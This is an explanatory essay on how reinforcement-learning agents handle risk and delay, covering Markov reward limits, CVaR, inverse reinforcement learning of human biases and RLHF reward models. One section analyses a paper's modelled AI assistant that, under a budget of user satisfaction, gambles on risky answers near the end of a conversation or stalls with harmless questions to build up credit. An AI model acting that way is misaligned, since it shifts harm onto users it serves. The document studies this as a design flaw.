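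An agent that only wants to reach $100 violates the fifth axiom. When it has nothing, it is indifferent between a future that pays $40 and one that pays nothing, since neither reaches $100. After it receives $60, it prefers the future that pays $40, because that brings its total to $100. The axiom requires the strength of the later preference to equal the strength of the earlier one multiplied by γ(t), but the earlier strength is zero, so no γ(t) can produce the later preference.

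The engineer can repair the problem by adding earnings to the state. "Last round with $60" and "last round with $90" are then different states, and the designer can give one point for finishing with at least $100 and nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are now the percentages in the table, so an ordinary learning algorithm can find the right policy. The same method works for any utility function U of the total, if each step earns

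U(new total) − U(old total)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final total minus the utility of the starting total. For example, with square-root utility, a $60 payment to an agent with nothing earns 7.75 points, and a further $40 earns 2.25. The total is 10, the square root of 100.

The agent must also observe its total earnings. If the designer tracks the total and awards the point correctly, but the agent's observations omit the total, the agent still can't distinguish $60 from $90 and succeeds only half the time. Adding the total also makes learning harder, because a task with 1,000 states and whole-dollar totals from $0 to $100 has 101,000 combinations of state and total.

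Bowling and colleagues describe a similar repair for an agent that maximizes its average total minus a penalty for variance. The agent first gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that its total is always 1. They attribute the failure of Markov rewards here to the fifth axiom, but a variance penalty can also violate independence. With a penalty of more than 2 per unit of variance, the agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0 but a sure 0 to a coin flip between them. Enlarging the state produces the right policy in their example, but no reward function ranks every gamble as this agent does.

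### Why reshaping the rewards is not enough

Applying a concave function, such as the square root, to each reward avoids the need for the larger state. This works for a single choice, such as $40 against a coin flip for $100, but over several payments it teaches the agent to split them up, because one payment of $100 earns 10 points while a hundred payments of $1 earn 100 points.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a designer can't express caution about the total return by choosing different rewards. Their result covers two Markov reward functions with the same states, actions and fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. If both functions rank all endless runs in the same order, one return must equal a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Caution about the total requires keeping the order of the runs while rescaling their returns nonlinearly,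 so no second Markov reward can turn an existing return into its exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility.

The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including ones that are impossible in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this matters. In an environment shaped like a branching tree, for instance, only one path leads to each state, so any transformation of the return is possible. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and her rewards could produce different behaviour in other environments.

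They also count a task as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies correctly. Under a weaker standard, where the reward only has to make the right policy optimal, a Markov reward can express any task whose best policy is a fixed choice of action for each state. The trading agent's task fails even this standard because its best policy depends on earnings that aren't included in the state.

The assumption of a fixed discount factor is important too. If the factor can vary from step to step, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) escapes the limit when the agent cares about its undiscounted total. For a payment x followed by a later total y,

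1 − e^(−α(x+y)) = (1 − e^(−αx)) + e^(−αx)(1 − e^(−αy))

This has the form of the rule in the Markov reward theorem, with a reward of 1 − e^(−αx) and a discount factor of e^(−αx). With α = 0.01, a payment of $100 earns 0.632 points and multiplies the weight of all later rewards by 0.368. The agent maximises its expected CARA utility without having to remember its earnings. (A loss needs a factor above 1, which Pitis allows.)

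The discount factor in this formula makes later rewards count for less because the agent already has $100, not because it has to wait for them. They would count for just as little if they arrived a second later. An engineer who finds a discount factor in a system's objective therefore can't assume that it represents patience.

CARA works here because an agent's past earnings don't affect its choices between later gambles. Bowling and colleagues show that this independence is the general condition. If γ(t) can be any nonnegative number, then given the first four axioms, the fifth is equivalent to requiring that no earlier step changes which of two futures the agent prefers. An agent with a target of $100 or a square-root utility violates this requirement.

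### Algorithms for risk-sensitive goals

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning keeps the rewards the same but changes how the agent evaluates returns, which it would otherwise average. Ronald Howard and James Matheson took this approach in 1972, using exponential (CARA) utility. The agent maximises the certainty equivalent of its whole return, and without discounting it can ignore what it has already earned. With discounting, if a dollar at step t counts as γᵗ dollars in the return, the agent treats gambles at that step as if its risk aversion were αγᵗ instead of α. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an agent that takes a sure $40 over an immediate coin flip for $100 will gamble if it faces the same choice at step 20, where it values the flip at about $48.50. The discount factor gradually removes the agent's caution, even if its designer wanted it to be cautious throughout.

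Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove that agents with smooth, strictly increasing utility functions generally become risk-neutral in this way at distant steps. They also give an example of how the two attitudes interact. An agent on a grid must choose one of six targets, and each of six agents prefers a different one. The agents differ only in their risk aversion (none, mild or strong) and in whether they discount exponentially, with γ = 0.8, or hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + t):

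| Moves to reach target | Equally likely payoffs | Agent that prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 or 0 | Risk-neutral, hyperbolic |
| 4 | 70 or 0 | Risk-neutral, exponential |
| 6 | 40 or 10 | Mildly averse, exponential |
| 8 | 20 for certain | Strongly averse, exponential |
| 10 | 70 or 20 | Mildly averse, hyperbolic |
| 12 | 40 or 30 | Strongly averse, hyperbolic |

With a switch to the hyperbolic curve, which is steeper at first and shallower later, the risk-neutral agent chooses a nearer target, but both cautious agents choose more distant ones. A designer therefore can't predict how a discount curve will change an agent's choices without knowing the agent's risk attitude.

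Many risk-sensitive methods use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. An agent that applies CVaR to its whole return at the start may later abandon its plan. Suppose an agent uses the worst 50% of cases. A coin flip pays $100 on tails. On heads, the agent must choose between a sure $40 and a second flip that pays $100 or nothing. At the start, the CVaR is $50 if the agent plans to take the second flip and $40 if it plans to take the sure $40, so it plans to flip. If the first coin lands heads, the CVaR of the second flip is $0, so an agent that reapplies CVaR at that point takes the $40 instead.

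Before the first toss, a plan to take the $40 has a CVaR of $40, because the worst half of cases are those in which the first coin lands heads. A plan to flip the second coin has a 25% chance of paying nothing, so the worst half of cases is split evenly between $0 and $100, for an average of $50. The agent therefore plans to flip. Once the first coin has landed heads, the agent applies the same rule to what remains. The worst half of cases for the second flip now pays nothing, so the agent takes the $40.

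The agent can keep to its plan by remembering a target. Under the original plan, the cut-off for the worst half was $100, and maximising CVaR amounts to minimising the average shortfall below that figure. After heads, the average shortfall is $60 if the agent takes the sure $40 and $50 if it flips, so it flips as planned. To do this in general, it has to track its earnings, as the trading agent did.

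The engineer can instead apply CVaR one step at a time, working backward from the last decision. The choice after heads is then worth $40, and so is the whole prospect. The agent always follows the resulting plan, but that plan is more cautious than the original measure required, since the plan to flip had a CVaR of $50.

An ordinary learning agent estimates only the average return from each action, so it can't distinguish a sure $50 from a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. Distributional methods estimate the probability of each possible return, and an engineer can then apply CVaR or another risk measure to that distribution. Moghimi and colleagues combine such a method with a record of the rewards collected so far, adjusted for discounting. Their agent also keeps track of the time and works backwards from a known final step. Moghimi and colleagues prove that this method gives the best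 policy for a broad class of risk attitudes and discount curves.

They also criticise the hyperbolic agent built by Fedus and colleagues, which applies its discount curve afresh at every step. Their own agent measures delay from the start of each run, so it has no reason to abandon its plan. When both agents used hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games, theirs did better on 39, and the median improvement across all 50 was about 18%. Training lasted 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. The experiment compares two ways of implementing hyperbolic discounting, so it gives no reason to think that hyperbolic discounting is a better goal than exponential discounting.

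### Is the discount factor part of the goal?

In the Markov reward theorem, γ(t) describes the designer's preferences, so it is part of the goal. Engineers often choose it for other reasons. Fedus and colleagues note that its size helps to stabilise learning, and that researchers have come to tune it like any other training setting. Distant rewards are hard to predict, and giving them less weight makes an agent's estimates less noisy. Moghimi and colleagues cite *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) in support of this benefit. (A regulariser is a device that keeps a learning system from fitting noise in its data.)

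Fedus and colleagues also found that an agent often learns better if it estimates its future rewards under many discount factors, whether or not it uses hyperbolic discounting. The extra estimates give the network additional training tasks, and their discount factors don't have to match anyone's time preferences.

To tell whether a discount is a training aid or part of the objective, a designer can ask whether she would keep it if learning were perfect. Suppose she will judge a game-playing agent by its final score but trains it with γ = 0.99. If the agent can have 10 points now or 20 points in 100 steps, it values the later points at 7.3 and takes the 10. She would have preferred the 20, so the discount was a training aid that distorted her goal. If the agent were instead managing payments for a user who wanted money early, the discount would belong in the objective.

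A discount factor chosen for convenience can also change its meaning unnoticed because, as Pitis points out, that meaning depends on how engineers divide time into steps. With γ = 0.99 per step, a reward loses half its weight in about 69 steps, which is 6.9 seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. If an engineer doubles the number of decisions per second without changing γ, the robot discounts future rewards twice as fast, and halving takes only 3.4 seconds. Even raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by over 10%.

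Some criteria do not require choosing a discount factor γ. Under the average-reward criterion, an agent maximises its long-run reward per step. Suppose that option A pays 10 now and 1 at every later step, while option B pays nothing now and 2 at every later step. B has the higher average, so an average-reward agent prefers it. A discounting agent prefers B only if γ is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91.

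The average-reward criterion ignores anything that happens only once. If option C pays 5 now and 2 at every later step, it has the same average as B, although it is clearly better. Blackwell optimality distinguishes the two. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. C meets this condition and B doesn't. Such a policy always exists if there are finitely many states and actions.

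The designer then doesn't have to pick a discount factor, but how close to 1 the factor must be depends on the environment. If A gave a reward of 1,000 now, B would be better only for γ above about 0.999, so an engineer who used 0.99 to approximate complete patience would get the wrong policy. Both criteria also imply a time preference, because under them any finite delay is worth accepting for a permanent improvement, however small. That may suit a system that controls a factory indefinitely, but not an assistant whose user needs money this month.

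### Risk attitudes that nobody wrote

An agent that maximizes a plain, undiscounted sum of rewards can still become cautious or reckless if it can run out of resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (NeurIPS 2025) studies agents whose rewards add to or subtract from a budget, where the run ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent has a reason to be cautious, because it loses all future rewards if it runs out, but also a reason to take risks, because it can't lose more than it has left.

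The paper's main example is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's accumulated satisfaction. The user ends the conversation if this falls to zero. With a budget of 10, the assistant's options are:

| Action | Possible rewards | Average | Average if losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90%: 10; 10%: −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95%: 10; 5%: −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

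The moderate answer has the highest average when the assistant bears its losses in full. But if only one round remains, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, since a loss of 100 counts no more than a loss of 10. If many rounds remain, it asks harmless questions to build up its budget. With 200 rounds left at about 7 points each, a 5% chance of losing the conversation means an expected loss of roughly 70 points, far more than any single answer can earn. In the policies the researchers computed, the agent stopped choosing the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer whatever the chance of running out.

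The user may still suffer the full loss of 100 after the conversation ends. Increasing the penalty for that outcome has no effect, because the assistant's own loss stops at 10 even if the designer sets the penalty at 1,000. The designer has to make a safer action more attractive instead. In the last round, adding more than 8 points to the reward for a neutral outcome would lead the assistant to ask for more detail. The bonus should apply only at low budgets, or the assistant would keep asking questions when it ought to answer. If every available action carried some risk of the very bad outcome, the paper offers no guarantee that changing the rewards could prevent it.

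The results assume a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly, so they may not apply directly to deployed systems. But they show how a choice made for technical reasons can change an agent's attitude to risk. For example, a developer might shorten the planning horizon to save computation, which makes surviving less valuable and can turn a cautious agent with a low budget into a reckless one. A lower discount factor has a similar effect because it reduces the value of the future rewards the agent would lose by running out of the resource.

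## Can a system recover people's attitudes from the choices they make?

Designers can try to learn a reward function from people's behaviour instead of writing it by hand, hoping to capture people's attitudes to risk and delay along with their goals. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that studies how to do this. It searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for good behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 2000, wanted to model how people and animals learn and to supply artificial agents with rewards.

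To work backwards from actions, a system needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to her actions. One of the most common is Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually choose the better option but make random mistakes, mostly when the options are close:

P(a) ∝ e^(βQ(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of action a, Q(a) is the expected return from that action, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. The return is usually averaged and discounted by a constant factor, so the model already assumes an attitude to risk and delay. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) note in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that most IRL models assume the person is risk-neutral.

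A system that assumes the wrong model of how people choose can infer absurd preferences. Suppose a user takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing nine times out of ten, and an engineer assumes Boltzmann rationality with a reward proportional to dollars. The flip pays $10 more on average, so under this model a user who liked money would choose it more than half the time. The best fit (with β set to 1) is therefore a reward of about −0.22 per dollar. An assistant that maximised this reward would give the user $10 rather than $40.

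The engineer could avoid this result by letting $40 and $100 have separate rewards. The model would then fit, but only because the rewards would include the user's caution. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that a learned reward can also absorb people's beliefs and constraints if the model leaves them out.

A good fit doesn't show that the behavioural model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, under a standard model closely related to Boltzmann rationality, some reward function explains any behaviour that gives every action some chance of being chosen. If the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, that reward function may not be her own. Engineers can sometimes detect this problem if they restrict which reward functions are possible. *Estimating cognitive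 biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention and found a road layout where even the best-fitting combination of extra rewards, random errors and discount rate did not capture the driver's behaviour.

### Three explanations for one choice

The user's preference for the $40 has at least three possible explanations. She may have square-root utility for money. She may value every dollar equally but weight probabilities by r(p) = p². Or she may maximize expected money but believe that this coin lands heads only 25% of the time. In all three cases she values the flip at $25.

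Many further questions would not separate these explanations. Repeating the same choice a thousand times only reduces the effect of random mistakes, and choices between sure sums show only that she prefers more money to less. Even changing the prize and stating the odds would not distinguish square-root utility from probability weighting if she still gets nothing when she loses, because both then give the same valuations.

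Other questions do separate them:

| Choice | Square-root utility | Weighting by p² | Belief that heads has a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40, or $100 on heads | Takes the $40 | Takes the $40 | Takes the $40 |
| $140, or $200 on heads and $100 on tails | Gambles | Takes the $140 | Takes the $140 |
| $40, or $100 on tails | Takes the $40 | Takes the $40 | Gambles |

The middle row adds $100 to every result, which makes the user with square-root utility less cautious but leaves the other two as cautious as before.

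This test works only because the designer guessed the right curve. A user with constant absolute risk aversion and α = 0.01 would also take the $140, since adding a fixed sum never changes her choices. The designer would have to change the stakes to distinguish her from someone who weights probabilities. She values a flip for $100 at $38 and a flip for $10 at $4.88. A user who weights a 50% chance as 38% also values the larger flip at $38, but the smaller one at only $3.80. Offered a sure $4 instead of the smaller flip, the second user would take it, while the first would still choose the flip. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of questions by picking situations likely to reveal unknown parts of a person's risk attitude, which helped their system learn faster.

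A user may also distrust the coin without having a definite belief about its bias. In an experiment named after Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions whichever colour wins, so their preference can't come from a belief that the other urn contains too few red balls. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. A user might similarly think that the chance of heads lies somewhere between 25% and 75%, and judge every bet by the worst figure in that range. She would value $100 on heads at $25 and $100 on tails at $25, exactly like the user who weights probabilities. Replacing the coin with an urn in which she has counted equal numbers of red and black balls would distinguish the two users, because she would value a $100 bet on either colour at $50, while the other user would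 still value it at $25.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, for some fixed biases, an observer who sees only actions can never distinguish a biased user of an AI system in one environment from an unbiased user in another. For confirmation bias, which depends on the user's beliefs, the observer can distinguish biased from unbiased users by intervening with a series of trials that give no reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's actions leave its beliefs about the world undetermined.

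An assistant needs to know which explanation is true because the right help depends on it. If the user wrongly distrusts a fair coin, the assistant should tell her the odds, after which she would want the flip. If $100 is worth less than twice as much to her as $40, she should have the $40. If she weights probabilities, the right response depends on whether that weighting is a mistake.

### Why simplicity doesn't identify the true explanation

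*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes the problem more general. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. A system that sees only her behaviour has to infer both. Any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with some planner, because a planner could ignore the rewards and always output the actions the system observed. The paper assumes that the system can already predict her perfectly, so watching her for longer would not help.

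Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. They find several absurd explanations among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She gets one point for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
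- She loses one point for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Some explanations of a person's choices take little more code than a description of the behaviour itself. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Simplicity therefore can't show whether a user who makes money wants it and is good at getting it, or wants to be poor and keeps failing.

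The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the paper concedes that its claim is false in some contrived languages. It also only conjectures that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, on the grounds that a sensible account would need a lot of detail about each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But the reversed explanations don't depend on this conjecture, and they are enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what someone wants.

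One objection is that people work out what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as roughly rational.

Researchers have proposed several assumptions about how people's choices relate to their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one of these, Boltzmann rationality, too strong because people's mistakes are systematic. They consider a 2019 method more promising. It starts by assuming noisy rationality, then adapts its model of how a person plans to fit that person's systematic errors. Another approach treats biases as the result of making the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this would work in practice, and object that it assumes human goals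 are roughly the same as evolution's.

Demonstrations from several environments also help once a designer has assumed a behavioural model. Lazzati and Metelli's model represents a person's risk attitude by a utility function, and behaviour in one environment only partly identifies that function. They find that observing the person in more environments reduces the ambiguity. This finding is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the model already specifies how utilities lead to actions.

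For the choice between $40 and the flip, a designer could assume that people prefer more money to less. This would rule out the explanation that the user wants to be poor, but square-root utility or probability weighting could still explain the choice. Telling these attitudes apart therefore requires more specific assumptions than finding only the direction of someone's preferences.

### Inferring preferences from impatient choices

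*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for hyperbolic discounting in its model of behaviour. Its examples involve people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead, even though another branch of the shop was closer to her starting point. If she knows the area and the branches are identical, neither a preference for doughnuts nor a preference for the café explains her route by itself. Her route does make sense if she prefers the café but values immediate rewards so highly that she gives in when she gets close to the doughnuts. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

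The researchers' program compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount curves and levels of random error, including whether the person foresees her own changes of mind. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is, given the route. In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as random error.

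The researchers compared these results with people's judgments. Of 50 people who saw the same three routes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result isn't clearly different from an even split. In another experiment, the researchers gave 120 people earlier evidence that the agent liked the café and told them that the agent knew the area. These people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for a route like Alice's, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for one like Beth's.

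These experiments suggest that people reason somewhat as the program does, but the experiments can't show that either the people or the program are right about anyone's real preferences. Evans and colleagues say that a priority for further work is to find a better standard than human judgment.

Even a correct model of a person's impatience may not be enough to correct for it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied what unlimited data would reveal about someone whose discount curve is already known. Suppose a user gives rewards one step away half the weight of immediate ones. She can stay at home for 6 points now or go to the gym. Two reward functions for the gym fit her behaviour equally well:

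| Reward for going to the gym | Value to her | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing now, 10 points next step | 5 | 9 |
| 5 points now, nothing next step | 5 | 5 |

Either way, she values the gym at 5 and usually stays at home. But a designer who wants an assistant to plan more patiently for her, with γ = 0.9, can't tell whether it should send her to the gym. It should if the first row is correct, since 9 is more than 6, but not if the second row is.

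Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where each run has limited length. If two discount curves give different relative weights to immediate and next-step rewards, every reward function has an alternative that leads to the same behaviour under one curve but different behaviour under the other. The result holds whether the user sticks to her first plan, fails to foresee her changes of mind, or plans around them. But observing the user in different conditions could help. For example, if the gym's later result took three steps to arrive, a user with the curve 1/(1+t) would value the first version at 2.5 and the second still at 5.

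### Inferring caution from how people drive

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for inferring caution from driving, based on ambiguity aversion, the tendency to judge bets by the worst plausible odds. In its model, a person considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each action by its average outcome under the worst of them. A person whose set contains only the true probabilities is risk-neutral, while one whose set contains every possibility considers only the worst case. The algorithm starts with every possibility and uses each observed decision to rule some out. In a simulated example with three possible events, it came close to the person's actual set after about 20 decisions.

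In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) extended the work with a realistic driving simulator. Ten people had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the other car carried on, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with a 30% chance of braking. Each participant practised for a minute, then drove for another minute to provide data for fitting the model. The researchers used a third minute of driving to test the model's predictions against those of a risk-neutral model.

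The paper describes three drivers in detail. One stayed about six car lengths behind and drove as if the chance of braking were between 50% and 85%. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's behavior about 22% better on average than the risk-neutral model did. It was 13–14% better for a second cautious driver, and the two models did equally well for the third driver, who stayed about three car lengths behind. When the risk-sensitive model did worse for the first driver, the cars were far apart and a collision was unlikely.

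The experiment shows that allowing for caution can improve predictions, but it doesn't show why the drivers were cautious. The researchers told participants what the other car might do, but not how often. The first driver may have given extra weight to the worst case or, after only a minute of practice, may have overestimated how often the car would brake. The fitted probabilities are the same in both cases.

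*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) estimates parameters for a person's risk preferences in grid worlds and in a ride-sharing example with some real data. Singh and colleagues criticise it for fixing the risk measure and the general form of the utility function in advance. The 2017 paper also notes that more revealing choices can be hard to observe, because some would expose people to so much risk that they refuse to take part.

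### Are these attitudes values or mistakes?

A system that has correctly identified a user's hyperbolic discount curve still has to treat the curve either as part of what she wants or as something that stops her from getting it. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system could predict his smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what he values.

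Skalse and Abate's main example supports correcting for preferences that change over time. A user can lose 1 point by buying a gym membership, lose 16 by exercising in the next step, and gain 30 in the step after that. She multiplies the value of an outcome t steps away by 1/(1+t). From home, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. An assistant that copied her changing preferences without foreseeing the change would waste her money in the same way.

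It is less clear what the assistant should do instead. Without any discounting, the plan is worth 13 points, far more than the user ever thinks it is worth. If the membership cost 10 points, the undiscounted total would still be 4, but she would value the plan at −8 from home. An assistant that removed all her impatience would therefore buy a membership she never wanted. It could make her choices consistent without removing her impatience by following the preferences she has at the start. Her curve may also come from an unknown hazard, in which case there may be no impatience to correct.

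Probability weighting is harder to classify. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that people treat low, middling and high probabilities differently, and that it can be hard to tell whether this comes from risk weighting or simple errors in reasoning about probability. Someone who acts on a false belief about the odds is making a mistake by her own standards. A designer could explain the odds and see whether the user changes her choice. If she has watched the coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and still prefers $40 to the flip, she isn't misjudging the odds.

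When a person gives extra weight to the worst possible result, those who see this weighting as a value can say that she understands her options and cares more about that result. Those who see it as a mistake can reply that it makes her inconsistent and open to exploitation, whatever she says on reflection. Asking people which view is right hasn't settled the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1974 experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choices. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side, but the argument may have corrected an error or only been persuasive.

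Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. A designer has to supply a standard for what counts as a mistake. The easiest standard to defend is to correct false beliefs about the odds and leave other attitudes alone, since the user would presumably want accurate information. It doesn't help with a smoker who knows all the facts and still acts against his own wishes.

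### Which ways of asking are reliable?

Questions that distinguish between explanations of a choice are useful only if people's answers are stable. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the evidence on self-reports, records of past behaviour and choices between lotteries, and concluded that lottery choices are the least trustworthy of the three.

A common method for measuring risk attitudes is the price list that Charles Holt and Susan Laury used in 2002. Participants make ten choices between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier gamble at the fifth choice. Depending on the conditions, 56–81% of participants were more cautious than that.

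The main ambiguity would remain even if users answered this list the same way every time. A user with square-root utility and one who weights probabilities by p² both choose the safer gamble six times and then switch, so they give the same ten answers.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Holt and Laury found that participants were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and that their caution grew with the stakes only when the money was real. Other studies have found that people are more cautious when selling lotteries than when buying them. A shift that affected everyone similarly might be correctable, but in a 2014 review Holt and Laury reported that even how participants rank by caution changes with the method.

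Asking people how willing they are to take risks seems to work better. Thomas Dohmen and his co-authors surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that answers to this question predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs, as well as reported smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation. Attitudes varied across areas such as health, driving and finance, but the correlations between areas were around 0.5, and a single factor explained about 60% of the variation.

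Clatterbuck and colleagues are more wary of self-reports about particular events, because people forget details and like to present themselves well. They prefer records of actual behaviour where these exist, such as a trading app's history of a user's investments. Such a record doesn't depend on memory, and it covers the same kind of decision an assistant would make for the user. But it may omit options the user considered, or make it look as if they rejected options they never noticed.

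A general rating is too coarse to set α or a weighting function r. It also can't show whether a user's caution comes from her utilities, her treatment of probabilities or her beliefs. The choices with an extra $100 or a reversed coin are designed to reveal this, but they are lottery questions of the kind that Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on. Clatterbuck and colleagues instead propose sorting users into broad classes by their answers to the general question, then adjusting an assistant's behaviour separately for each area of life as it observes what the user does.

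## What attitudes does a reward model trained on human comparisons carry?

Chatbot developers usually show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into an objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes three steps: developers collect the comparisons, train a reward model on them, and then train the language model to score well without drifting far from where it started. Developers rarely ask the raters about gambles or delays, but the reward model's scores still affect how the language model treats both.

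### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is a network that takes a request and an answer as input and outputs one number, the score. Engineers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split among raters, a gap of 1 point predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 4 predicts 98.2%. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to two options. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

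The language model then learns to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance, called the KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, explain that pursuing the score alone might cost the model other qualities, such as grammatical text. The first term is a plain average, so it treats the scores as if they were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

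### What the spacing of the scores measures

An invented example shows why this matters. Users ask a chatbot when various bridges opened. It always knows the decade, but if it names an exact year it is right only half the time. Two groups of raters compare the three possible answers:

| | Exact year beats decade | Decade beats wrong year | Scores for exact year, decade, wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
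| First group | 73% | 98.2% | 5, 4, 0 |
| Second group | 98.2% | 73% | 5, 1, 0 |

Both groups rank the answers in the same order, and guessing a year averages 2.5 points under either group's scores. The first group gives the decade 4 points, so a chatbot trained on its scores answers with the decade. The second group gives the decade only 1 point, so a chatbot trained on its scores guesses a year. On a scale from 0 to 1, the decade has a utility of 0.8 for the first chatbot and 0.2 for the second, so the first should guess only when it is more than 80% sure of the year, and the second whenever it is more than 20% sure.

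No rater chose between a sure answer and a gamble. The spacing between the rewards came entirely from how often the raters agreed. The second group may dislike wrong years as much as the first, but may have checked fewer years and missed many errors. If so, their careless checking made the chatbot more likely to risk giving a wrong year.

Full agreement is no better, because if every rater prefers the exact year to the decade and the decade to a wrong year, the formula fits best with infinitely large gaps between the scores. One remedy, used in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), is to add a small penalty for large scores. If raters compare every pair equally often, the penalty puts the decade's score exactly halfway between the other two, by symmetry. The chatbot is then indifferent between giving the decade and guessing, whether the middle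 answer is nearly perfect or nearly useless.

The scores would be proper utilities only if two conditions held. First, raters' errors would have to follow the Bradley–Terry curve with the same spread for every pair, so that the level of agreement depended only on how far apart people find two answers. Second, that distance would have to match how people would weigh the answers in a gamble, which is close to assuming Bernoulli's hypothesis. Engineers can partly test the first condition. In the example, the formula predicts that 99.3% of raters will prefer the exact year to a wrong one, so it doesn't fit if only 90% do. Comparisons that involve no gambles can't test the second condition.

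### When raters disagree

Raters also differ in what they want. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a lower score.

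Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units. Including it raises utility by 3.2 units on average. But the comparisons record only which answer each user prefers, not how much she cares, so if 80% of them go against including the information, an answer with it scores about 1.4 points lower than one without it.

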